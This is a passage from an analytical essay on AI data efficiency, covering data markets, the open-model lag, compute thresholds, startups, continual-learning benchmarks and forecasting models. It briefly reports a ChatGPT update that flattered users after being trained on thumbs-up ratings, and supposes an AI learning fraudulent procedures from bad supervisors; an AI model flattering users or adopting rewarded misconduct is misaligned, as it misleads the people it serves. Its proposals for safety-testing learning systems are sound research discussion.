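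Tucker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if the marginal value of data rose, it might become worthwhile to pay doctors or lawyers to label it. Something close to that has happened, probably in part because earlier gains from pretraining made expert data more valuable. A few hundred worked examples from lawyers are nearly useless for training a network from scratch, but they can add a new skill to a model already trained on much of the web.

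Further gains in data efficiency could enlarge this market or shrink it. If teaching a skill took one expert a week instead of hundreds of experts, AI companies would spend far less on each skill. But they would also find it worthwhile to teach many more skills, including ones as narrow as the procedures of a single office. If the cost per skill fell a hundredfold, total spending would grow only if companies paid for more than a hundred times as many skills.

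The effect on competition is easier to predict. Teaching a model a skill is a fixed cost, and Patel points out that a developer can spread it over billions of sessions. A company with few users can't, so expensive training data gives companies with the most customers an advantage. Human-level data efficiency would remove much of that advantage. This seems the best argument that it would let small companies compete on more equal terms, and it holds even if they have less data than large ones.

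Ordinary text would probably be cheap to license, because a developer that needed only 1,500 good books could choose among many publishers. The owner of unique records, such as a manufacturer's repair logs, could probably still charge a high price, because even a data-efficient model can't learn facts that are missing from its training data. Those records would also be worth more to a buyer whose model could learn a whole job from them.

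### Why open models are only months behind

The lag between the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best closed models is a rough measure of how long a leading company's advantage lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that this lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

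Patel thinks the lag is short because data drives most progress. A competitor can send questions to a leading model and train its own model on the answers, a form of distillation. It can't learn the leader's network design or training tricks that way. If those drove most progress, he argues, catching up would be harder than it has been.

Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2.5-fold yearly gain in compute efficiency. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by only about a quarter in four months. A developer with much less compute than the leaders therefore couldn't catch up in that time just by waiting for methods to improve. It would need a shortcut, and distillation is an obvious one.

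But distillation copies a model's abilities wherever they came from. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble into a single model that kept most of the ensemble's advantage, which had come from extra computation and a better method rather than more data. A follower could copy such an advantage without learning how the leader got it. The short lag is therefore evidence that a model's answers are easy to copy, but only weak evidence that its abilities came from data.

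Training tricks also spread through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent discovery by other researchers, even though companies have become secretive about their methods (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

The size of the lag also depends on the test. On a benchmark of furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, uses another general index and finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. That figure is the time since a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score of 51. It doesn't measure how long open models will need to reach 60, the score of the best closed model at the time. All these figures count from release dates, so they leave out any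 time a company spends using a model privately first.

A lead of a few months can still be worth a lot. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Anthropic grew this large with competitors close behind, which fits the view that small differences in performance can bring large rewards, though brand and sales contracts surely matter too.

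A method for human-level data efficiency might not spread in four months, because querying a model reveals its skills but not the algorithm used to train it. If one company kept the algorithm secret, competitors could copy each finished skill but would still need more data to train the next one themselves. But the genome argument suggests that the algorithm could be short, which would make it easy for one employee to take to another company. A competitor that had the method would also find distillation easier, since a few hundred answers might be enough to copy a skill.

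### Whether compute becomes more or less valuable

The methods found so far, such as those in the Slowrun contest, mostly save data by using more compute. If researchers close the rest of the gap with humans in the same way, chips will become the main scarce input.

Better data efficiency would favour the companies that already have the most chips. A shortage of public text holds them back more than anyone else because they can't buy more of it, and needing less data would make their extra compute more useful again. Pilz and colleagues apply the access and performance effects to compute and find that the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first, even as older ones get cheaper. In practice, these companies also increase their spending faster than others, which widens the lead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where smaller developers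 eventually catch up.

In the opposite case, whatever lets people learn from little data also reduces the compute that learning takes. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. Even without so large a gain, using less text saves compute if each token takes the same amount to process. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Training it on one pass over an adult's 200 million tokens would take 6 × 10^21, or 1/200,000 as many. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, about 170 chips could do that in a day.

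Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford this, so a published method would bring in many new developers. If the method were kept secret, one company, possibly a small one, could pull ahead without building a data centre that anyone would notice.

Chips would still be valuable if training became cheap, because trained models need chips to run. An AI that could learn any office job from a few months of examples would be worth running in very large numbers. Chips would matter less for training models and more for how much work the models could do, so companies with many chips would keep an advantage even if thousands of others had equally good models.

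On present evidence, the case in which compute becomes scarcer looks more likely, at least for the next few years. Most of the measured data savings require extra computation, and the exceptions, such as training on cellular automata first, save little data. But none of these methods comes near human-level data efficiency, so they are a poor guide to how much computation a method that reached it would need.

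### Rules based on training compute

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The reasoning is that the most capable models, and so probably the most dangerous, take the most compute, and that large computing projects are relatively easy to find.

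A data-efficient model could fall above or below the EU threshold, depending on how many passes it makes over its training text. Training the brain-sized network in the scaling-law example for one pass would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about an eightieth of the threshold. With 960 passes, the number in the largest Slowrun result, it would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than ten times the threshold.

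If data efficiency takes a lot of compute, thresholds based on compute would keep working as long as regulators count all of it. Otherwise, a developer could train an ensemble whose members each stay below the limit, or distil a large ensemble into a small model and report only the small model's compute. A sensible count would include every pass over the data, every member of the ensemble and the compute used to produce any synthetic text.

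If human-level learning takes little compute, a threshold of 10^25 operations would not cover the systems it is meant to cover. Lowering it wouldn't help much, because a threshold low enough to cover a training run of 6 × 10^21 operations would also cover a model with half a billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is far weaker than today's leading models. Regulators would have to rely more on testing what models can do and monitoring how companies use them. Pilz and colleagues already suggest monitoring large-scale deployments, which would need many chips even if training didn't.

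They also expect that supervising only the largest developers will be enough for a limited time. Those developers are likely to find dangerous abilities first, and governments can prepare defences before others catch up. How long others take to catch up depends on how quickly training costs fall. By their figures, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 200-fold in four years. At that rate, a 200,000-fold fall would take about nine years. A new learning method that cut costs by that much at once would leave governments almost no time to prepare, unless its inventors kept it secret.

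### Companies betting on data efficiency

At least two young companies have made learning from less data a central aim. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab that Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in late 2025, raised $180 million in January 2026. In October, with no product on sale, it raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026).

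The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. This estimate is in the upper part of the range that published word counts support, and it measures the gap, not progress in closing it. The founders think a solution may need new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Sequoia, one of the investors, describes the aim in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* as models inspired by the data efficiency of biology.

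Flapping Airplanes is trying to save compute as well as data. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that he expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data, and the company is writing its own software to get more work out of Nvidia's chips. This suggests that the founders don't expect compute to become nearly worthless soon. They plan to sell the technology to other companies eventually, and buyers with the most data and customers might gain more from it than small ones.

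Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder, he aims to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. At its launch, the company claimed to be developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and network designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company also plans to automate its own research.

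Tworek was reportedly seeking $500 million to $1 billion. *Core Automation*, a profile by Sacra, which tracks private firms, reports a first round of $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. It also describes early talks in May 2026 about raising another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has invested in both companies, so it either doesn't expect data-efficient AI to hurt its sales or wants a share of the profits if it does.

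Tworek's hundredfold saving would cut a training set of 40 trillion tokens to 400 billion. That is still about 2,000 times as much language as an adult has taken in. A developer could gather that much text easily, but very few employers have that much in their own files.

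## Tests and products that learn while in use

Few employers have 400 billion tokens of records. One person's experience of one job amounts to far less, yet new employees learn from it. Current AI models mostly can't, so developers train them in advance on the kinds of tasks they expect customers to need. Several tests in 2026 measured how much models can still learn after training. The best model now figures out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person, but over longer runs of professional work, models have gained much less from experience.

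### A new employee's first three months

Suppose a company hires an accountant, and she works about 480 hours in her first three months. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, she hears and reads about a million words, or 1.25 million tokens. She sees the company close its monthly books three times. A colleague mentions once that a certain supplier always puts the wrong tax code on its invoices, and she gets one of those invoices wrong before she learns to remember this. By the fourth month she can close the books alone.

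The company can't give a model the hundreds or thousands of scored attempts that reinforcement learning uses. It has three monthly closes for the model to learn from, it can't rerun last month with real suppliers and banks, and nobody has written a program to score the results. An AI developer therefore has to build practice tasks beforehand for accounting in general, and those tasks won't include this company's supplier with the wrong tax code.

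An AI with human-level data efficiency could watch the first close, attempt the second with someone checking, and do most of the third. It would also have some advantages over the accountant, such as being able to read five years of the department's email on its first afternoon. But it would still have to wait three months for the third close, because the company closes its books only once a month.

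### Where a system keeps what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built with more than 50 professionals, describes learning after release with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and s is whatever the surrounding software stores outside the model, such as notes and saved procedures. The learning method U uses new experience e to update θ, s, or both. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex keep memories and skills in s.

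In-context learning changes neither. Forethought considers it already much more data-efficient than training from scratch. Several current models accept about a million tokens at once, which would almost hold the accountant's first three months but not her first year. Each new token also takes more computation as the input grows, and the model loses everything it learned when the session ends.

The usual remedy is to store notes. After each task, the model writes down what it learned, and before the next one, software searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The notes last indefinitely, but the model loses anything it didn't write down, anything that is hard to put into words, and anything the search fails to find. An accountant who woke each morning with only her notes could look up the tax code, but she would find it harder to recover her sense of which numbers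 look wrong.

Fine-tuning on user data changes the model's parameters. A developer collects examples of the work, trains the model further on them and releases a new version, which retains what it learned for as long as it is in use. New training can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that has been known since 1989. Developers can reduce it by mixing in old examples or by limiting changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. They can also freeze the original model and train a small set of added parameters, which makes it practical to keep a separate set for each customer. None of these methods helps the model learn more from each example, so training on a single memo does little.

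Test-time training updates parameters while the model is reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model whose attention layers look back over only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain something of the earlier text, the model trains on it in a loop:

1. It reads 1,000 tokens, predicting each one from those before it.
2. The software calculates the average loss, ℓ, on those predictions.
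3. It adjusts the parameters W slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: W_new = W_old − η∇ℓ, where η sets the size of the step.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the adjusted parameters.

Only one type of layer changes, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each block there also has a second layer of that type, which stays frozen to protect what the model learned in ordinary training.

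Tandon and colleagues chose the starting parameters by minimising the model's loss as it makes these updates, so the original training prepares the model to learn quickly later. In a small demonstration, the same updates barely helped a model with ordinary starting parameters.

With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of input, the model predicted text slightly better than one that attended to everything, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at exact recall. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found it 99% of the time and the new model only 6%. The new model scored 13% with 64,000 tokens and 24% with 32,000. These rates almost exactly match the chances that a randomly placed passkey falls within the last 8,000 tokens, so the parameter updates seem to have preserved hardly any passkeys.

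The method also discards its parameter updates before each new document. A developer could save them instead, but then what the model learns from one document might overwrite what it learned from another, as in fine-tuning. A system doing the accountant's job would probably need to store account numbers in notes and judgement in its parameters. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) sets up a direct comparison of learning in the input, in the parameters and in both.

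### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) provides the clearest comparison so far of how well people and AI learn something new on the spot. It is part of a series of general intelligence tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark has 135 small games, each played on a grid of coloured cells with a few controls. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from the web would help as little as possible.

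Scores depend on how many actions a player takes. Thinking is free, so the test measures how much experience a system needs and ignores how much computation it uses. The score for a completed level is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice the testers stop it at five times the human number, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

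People can solve every game in the set, in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. But OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37%, but the foundation later revised the first published scores.) By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another harness.

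The two harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. On the standard one, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
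| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory helped far more than extra reasoning. OpenAI had already found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

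Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The fair measure of progress since March is the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. The 99.9% is still a legitimate score. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A system learning on the job would use the best memory available, so the 99.9% is probably the better guide to what a product could do.

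With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even once AI could finish the games. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

So even if an AI needs far more training data than a person does, it isn't necessarily much worse at learning something on the spot. It's unclear how far this result extends to jobs, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and most take a person only a few minutes. The scoring also doesn't count computation, which allowed Astra's fee to reach about $340 per game, compared with about $13 before bonuses for a human tester.

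Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier version of the test, used the right colour for each number although the prompt never gave the code. Opus 5's developers could have trained it on games of the new kind, since the format was public by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games called Witness, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The comparison with people is still meaningful, because they also bring a lifetime of practice to new games, but a model that needs few moves in the test may be drawing on a lot of earlier data.

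### Learning from a manual and from a series of tasks

Jobs require people to learn from documents as well as by trial and error. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models learn from 500 sets of material that they couldn't have learned in training. Experts invented legal systems and programming languages, altered existing documents, or used very obscure sources. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the material, a model solved under 1%, so the tasks require learning from it. Models did worst when they had to infer a rule from data or work out how a simulated environment behaved, solving 11.8% of these tasks on average.

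These scores are from models about a year old, and Astra would probably do much better, but the reasons for failure are still informative. Dou and colleagues found that many errors came from ignoring what the material contained. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their source and found that the material stated 72% of them explicitly. None of the twelve representative methods it tested for helping models use such material improved much on putting the whole text in the input. A model that overlooks a stated rule doesn't need more examples of it, so low scores here are weak evidence of poor data efficiency.

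*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the best measure of learning from a series of tasks. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher by using fewer. An agent that learns the layout early should need far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

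The researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. The normalised gain is

g = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average score and r_max is the highest possible. A strong model that learns nothing gets zero, however well it does. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the input. The newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% in the same set-up, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better learner, though the margins of error are wide.

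Systems with dedicated memory mostly did worse than plain in-context learning. Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes, and ACE, an elaborate memory system, gained only 8.6% while costing more than any other. Agents often made a wrong assumption early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted within each phase of a task but carried almost nothing useful into the next. On the epidemiology tasks, no system found the pattern that experts had judged learnable.

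The formula's maximum is a perfect score rather than human performance, so a 25.4% gain doesn't mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. The tests also cover only tens of problems in a row and leave out methods that update a model's parameters.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 sequences of five assignments each, in 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences. Both figures are low partly because one failure rules out every later assignment. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would do about as well, passing 46% of all assignments and completing 24% of the sequences. These totals show no sign that experience raises the pass rate, but the later assignments may be harder,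 which would hide any learning.

Letting agents retry a failed assignment after feedback raised the median pass rate by 5.3 points. Some of that gain comes simply from having another attempt. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* avoids this by scoring only the first attempts at each task, before the agent has learned anything from that task. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses the same kind of control as Asawa and colleagues, running 100 related tasks in sequence and then independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether work on one machine-learning problem helps an agent with the next.

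### Products that train on live use

Most AI products learn from customers only through saved notes, or when the developer trains a later version. A few update their parameters much faster. Google's phone keyboard has used federated learning since 2017. Each phone trains a copy of a small prediction model on what its owner types and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A server then averages the phones' changes into a new model for everyone.

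In September 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It releases a version, records which suggestions people accept, trains on those decisions and releases the next version. Each round took an hour and a half to two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Cursor could do this because the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, so one round covers about 30 million. The accountant makes perhaps a hundred decisions a day that anyone could score, and most of the feedback on them arrives weeks later. Cursor's method shows that training on live use works when millions of people do the same small task, but it doesn't solve how to learn one person's job.

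### Pooling what many copies learn

Sharing experience between workplaces can partly make up for poor data efficiency. If a model needs 10,000 examples of a month-end close, about 3,300 companies could provide them in a quarter, at three each. But pooling only helps with what those companies have in common. It can't supply thousands of examples of one company's quirks, so a model needs to be data-efficient to learn them.

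Combining the two would be much more powerful than either. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described releasing a system that resembles a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old. It would know little about any profession and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor after release, partly by trial and error. Patel added that copies of an AI might be able to merge what they know, which people can't do. If copies learned every job in the economy at the same time and combined their lessons, the AI would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own algorithms.

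A thousand copies, each working for three months, would gather 250 years of experience between them. A new copy could start with all of that experience, whereas a person who changes profession has to start again near the bottom.

Sutskever expected companies to specialise, so he didn't think one system would necessarily end up doing everything. He reasoned that a company that had spent heavily on learning one field would be hard to catch, and its competitors might prefer to learn another. That seems plausible if learning stays expensive. If learning a field became as cheap as hiring a graduate, specialisation would protect a company much less.

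Merging what the copies learn is hard. If a thousand copies each learn something different and a server averages their parameter changes, each lesson ends up at about a thousandth of its original strength. Two copies may also change the same parameters in opposite directions. Averaging works for a keyboard because most people's typing produces similar parameter changes. One alternative is to train a single model on the raw experience of all the copies, but this brings back catastrophic forgetting and requires companies to hand over their records. Another is for copies to share written notes. That is simple, but notes from different workplaces will contradict each other, and the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested were bad at discarding outdated beliefs even from a single task.

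Privacy gets harder to protect as data efficiency improves. A standard protection, called differential privacy, adds enough random noise during training that the finished model would be almost the same without any one person's data. This works well for patterns that thousands of people share. But an efficient learner is valuable because it can learn from a single case, and the noise would erase what it learned that way. A sensible arrangement would keep what the model learns from one company in that company's copy and pool only what it learns from many companies, though companies may refuse even that.

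The last problem is bad feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. An AI accountant could go wrong in the same way if managers rewarded it for numbers that looked good. Sabotage would also be easier, since a system that can learn a procedure from one honest example might learn a fraudulent one just as quickly. If the copies pooled their lessons, one office's bad lesson could reach every other office.

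### Testing a system that will change

Tests before release normally measure what a model can do at that moment. For a system that keeps learning, those results only describe its starting point. If it learned like a person, passing a safety test in January would be only limited evidence of how it would behave in December.

Developers can still test how the system learns. They could give a copy several months of simulated work, then repeat the original safety tests and compare its results with those of a fresh copy. This adapts the method of Asawa and colleagues to measure safety instead of task scores. Some copies should have honest supervisors, while others should have supervisors who are careless or reward rule-breaking. The results would show how much bad teaching it takes to change the system's behaviour, and whether good teaching can reverse the change.

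Developers can also measure how quickly a system could learn a dangerous subject. They sometimes remove hazardous material, such as instructions for growing pathogens, from a model's training data, but this gives little protection if the model can master the subject from one user-supplied textbook. They can test for this safely by giving the model invented technical material of similar difficulty, as in *CL-bench*, and measuring how much skill it gains. This test becomes more important as data efficiency improves.

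No set of simulations can cover everything a system will meet in thousands of workplaces over several years. How much this matters depends partly on where the system stores what it learns. If the lessons are in written notes, a supervisor can read them, delete a bad one and rerun the tests. If they are in the parameters, nobody can yet read them reliably, so the developer has to save earlier versions and restore one when something fails. Resetting the parameters after each session, as in the method from Tandon and colleagues, returns the system to a state the developer has tested, but it prevents lasting learning.

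Developers can also treat each pooled update as a new release and test it before it reaches other copies. With updates every two hours, only automated tests would be fast enough, and these can miss problems. OpenAI's flattering update looked good in automated evaluations and in trials with users, although some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off.

The European Union's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems specify in advance how a system may change as it learns. Changes within those limits don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. This works well for a medical scanner that adjusts to a hospital's equipment, but badly for a general learner, because its provider can't list everything it might learn.

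If what an AI learns at one company stays there, the developer would never test it, so the company would have to. Companies already check people through probation periods, limits on what new staff can sign, and audits. They would probably need the same precautions for an AI that learned on the job, and a new audit whenever its duties changed.

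## What quantitative forecasting models assume about learning efficiency

An AI that learned a job the way a new employee does would presumably automate that job sooner than one that needed thousands of practice tasks. Yet most of the well-known models that forecast when AI will automate work have no separate variable for data. They track computation and the efficiency of algorithms, so better learning affects their forecasts only to the extent that it saves computation. The main exception is a model from 2020, which calculates how much experience an AI would need. Its most heavily weighted cases require a million human lifetimes of experience or more.

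### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020, where "transformative" roughly means able to raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. It derived several candidate answers from biology. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, these include the computation a brain performs while growing up, the computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved, and three estimates that combine the brain's processing power with scaling laws for neural networks.

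The lifetime anchor assumes that AI learns about as efficiently as people do. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, growing up takes

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Even assuming the lifetime was the right comparison, Cotra set the median requirement for AI about a thousand times above this figure, at 10^27. One reason was that models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training, which is about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason was that developers might have to reproduce whatever useful expectations babies are born with.

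The neural-network anchors use scaling laws to derive the data requirement from the size of the model:

training compute = F × H × K · P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, about 10^16, or ten times Cotra's figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K · P^α is the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, doubling the number of parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company.

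The median requirement is between 10^31 and 10^38 operations, depending on H. Dividing by F converts this into an amount of experience, which ranges from about 10^15 seconds, or a million lifetimes, to about ten trillion lifetimes. Cotra assumed that developers could get the data and estimated only the cost of processing it.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a probability of about 5%, and the three neural-network anchors about 65% between them. She thought the lifetime anchor could be right if a model much smaller than the brain were enough, or if researchers found a way, within a few years of trying, for a large model to learn from far less data. She knew of no plausible way to do the latter. She also thought that if 10^24 operations or a little more were enough to train a transformative model, some rich company would already have done it. The report's timeline calculation assumed that the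 lifetime requirement would halve every 3.5 years and fall at most a hundredfold, a drop that would take 23 years.

Human-like learning also appears in the cases that require the most training compute. The long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors assume that a transformative AI needs some ability that evolution took a very long time to produce, and efficient learning is Cotra's main example. Developers would have to train a model on the task of learning new skills, with each practice episode lasting months or years. They would need an enormous training run to reach human-level data efficiency, which would save data only after that run was finished.

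### Six years of larger training runs

In 2020, the largest training runs used about 10^23 operations. Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and half of her median for the lifetime anchor. Algorithms have also improved. If their efficiency tripled each year, a run of that size in mid-2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 methods, a hundred times the lifetime median.

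The world economy is not growing at 30% a year, which is good evidence that current methods are far less efficient than a brain. This counts against the lifetime anchor as a forecast of what researchers would achieve quickly. But it is weak evidence about whether an efficient learning method exists, because developers used these operations on methods that need trillions of tokens. The estimate of 10^24 operations for a lifetime is also rough. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second instead of 10^15, a lifetime takes 10^26, and Grok 4 used only five times as much.

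The neural-network anchors haven't been fairly tested yet. The one that requires the least compute has a median of 10^31 FLOP, which the largest training runs would reach around the middle of 2027 if recent growth continues.

Later results have weakened one of Cotra's arguments. She calculated that if learning to learn were as cheap as the genome anchor implies, about $2 million would have been enough to train a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. No such model existed, which she took as substantial evidence against that anchor. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people on the unfamiliar games in *ARC-AGI-3*. It surely cost far more than $2 million to train, so this result doesn't vindicate the genome anchor. But fast learning within a task emerged without anyone doing the kind of long-horizon training that Cotra thought it might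 require.

### Better learning as extra compute

Davidson extended Cotra's work into a model of the whole economy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tracks effective compute, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Better algorithms raise the first factor, software efficiency, which doubles if a new method trains the same model with half as many operations. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lays out three core equations, which govern the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. None governs data, and Davidson lists the omission of data and training environments among the model's limitations.

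Davidson's central estimate is that training an AI to do essentially all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that 10^32 would be enough for 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. He calls the time between these two points takeoff, so the term covers a period before AI goes from human ability to far beyond it. In his simulations, takeoff lasts a median of about three years. He adopted Cotra's assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and noted that a shorter doubling time would bring full automation forward by two to five years. His median date was 2043, ten years before Cotra's.

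The model has no milestone for human-level learning, although reaching it could be a very large step. If an adult's 200 million tokens were enough to train a model as large and as capable as 40 trillion tokens do now, software efficiency would rise 200,000-fold. That is twenty times the model's entire gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. Davidson's simulations can't produce such a jump because they assume that AI improves smoothly with research effort and within the current approach. He used his judgment to widen his final estimates, partly to allow for surprises.

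One of his arguments about that distance does involve data efficiency. In what he calls a heroic extrapolation from studies of people, he suggests that a brain ten times larger might be 120 IQ points smarter. That brain would use ten times the computation, because it would still learn from one lifetime of experience, whereas a model ten times larger would use a hundred times the computation, because it would normally be trained on ten times the data as well. By this reasoning, the distance would be much shorter for an AI that learned as people do.

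*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, also simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. It leaves out the supply, cost and quality of data, and its documentation warns that this could make its dates for automation too early. Unlike Davidson's central case, it gives algorithms a ceiling and slows their growth as they approach it:

growth rate of S = g × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

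S is software efficiency, S_0 is its level in 2025, S_max is the ceiling, and g is what the growth rate would be without a ceiling, initially 70% a year. Growth has fallen by half when S is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

The ceiling on efficiency gains is mostly guesswork. One guide is the brain. Davidson's training estimate of 10^36 operations is 10^12 times the 10^24 operations in a human lifetime, so a learner as good as the brain would be a trillion times more efficient. If the AI performs 10^16 operations a second, as Cotra assumed, almost all of that difference comes from the AI needing about 100 billion lifetimes of experience instead of one. A second guide is an estimate that an image classifier could in principle have needed ten billion times less computation. The third is past progress, which suggests that a further 10,000-fold gain is more likely than not. Epoch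 chose a range from 50-fold to 100-million-fold. Its documentation gives the default as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another.

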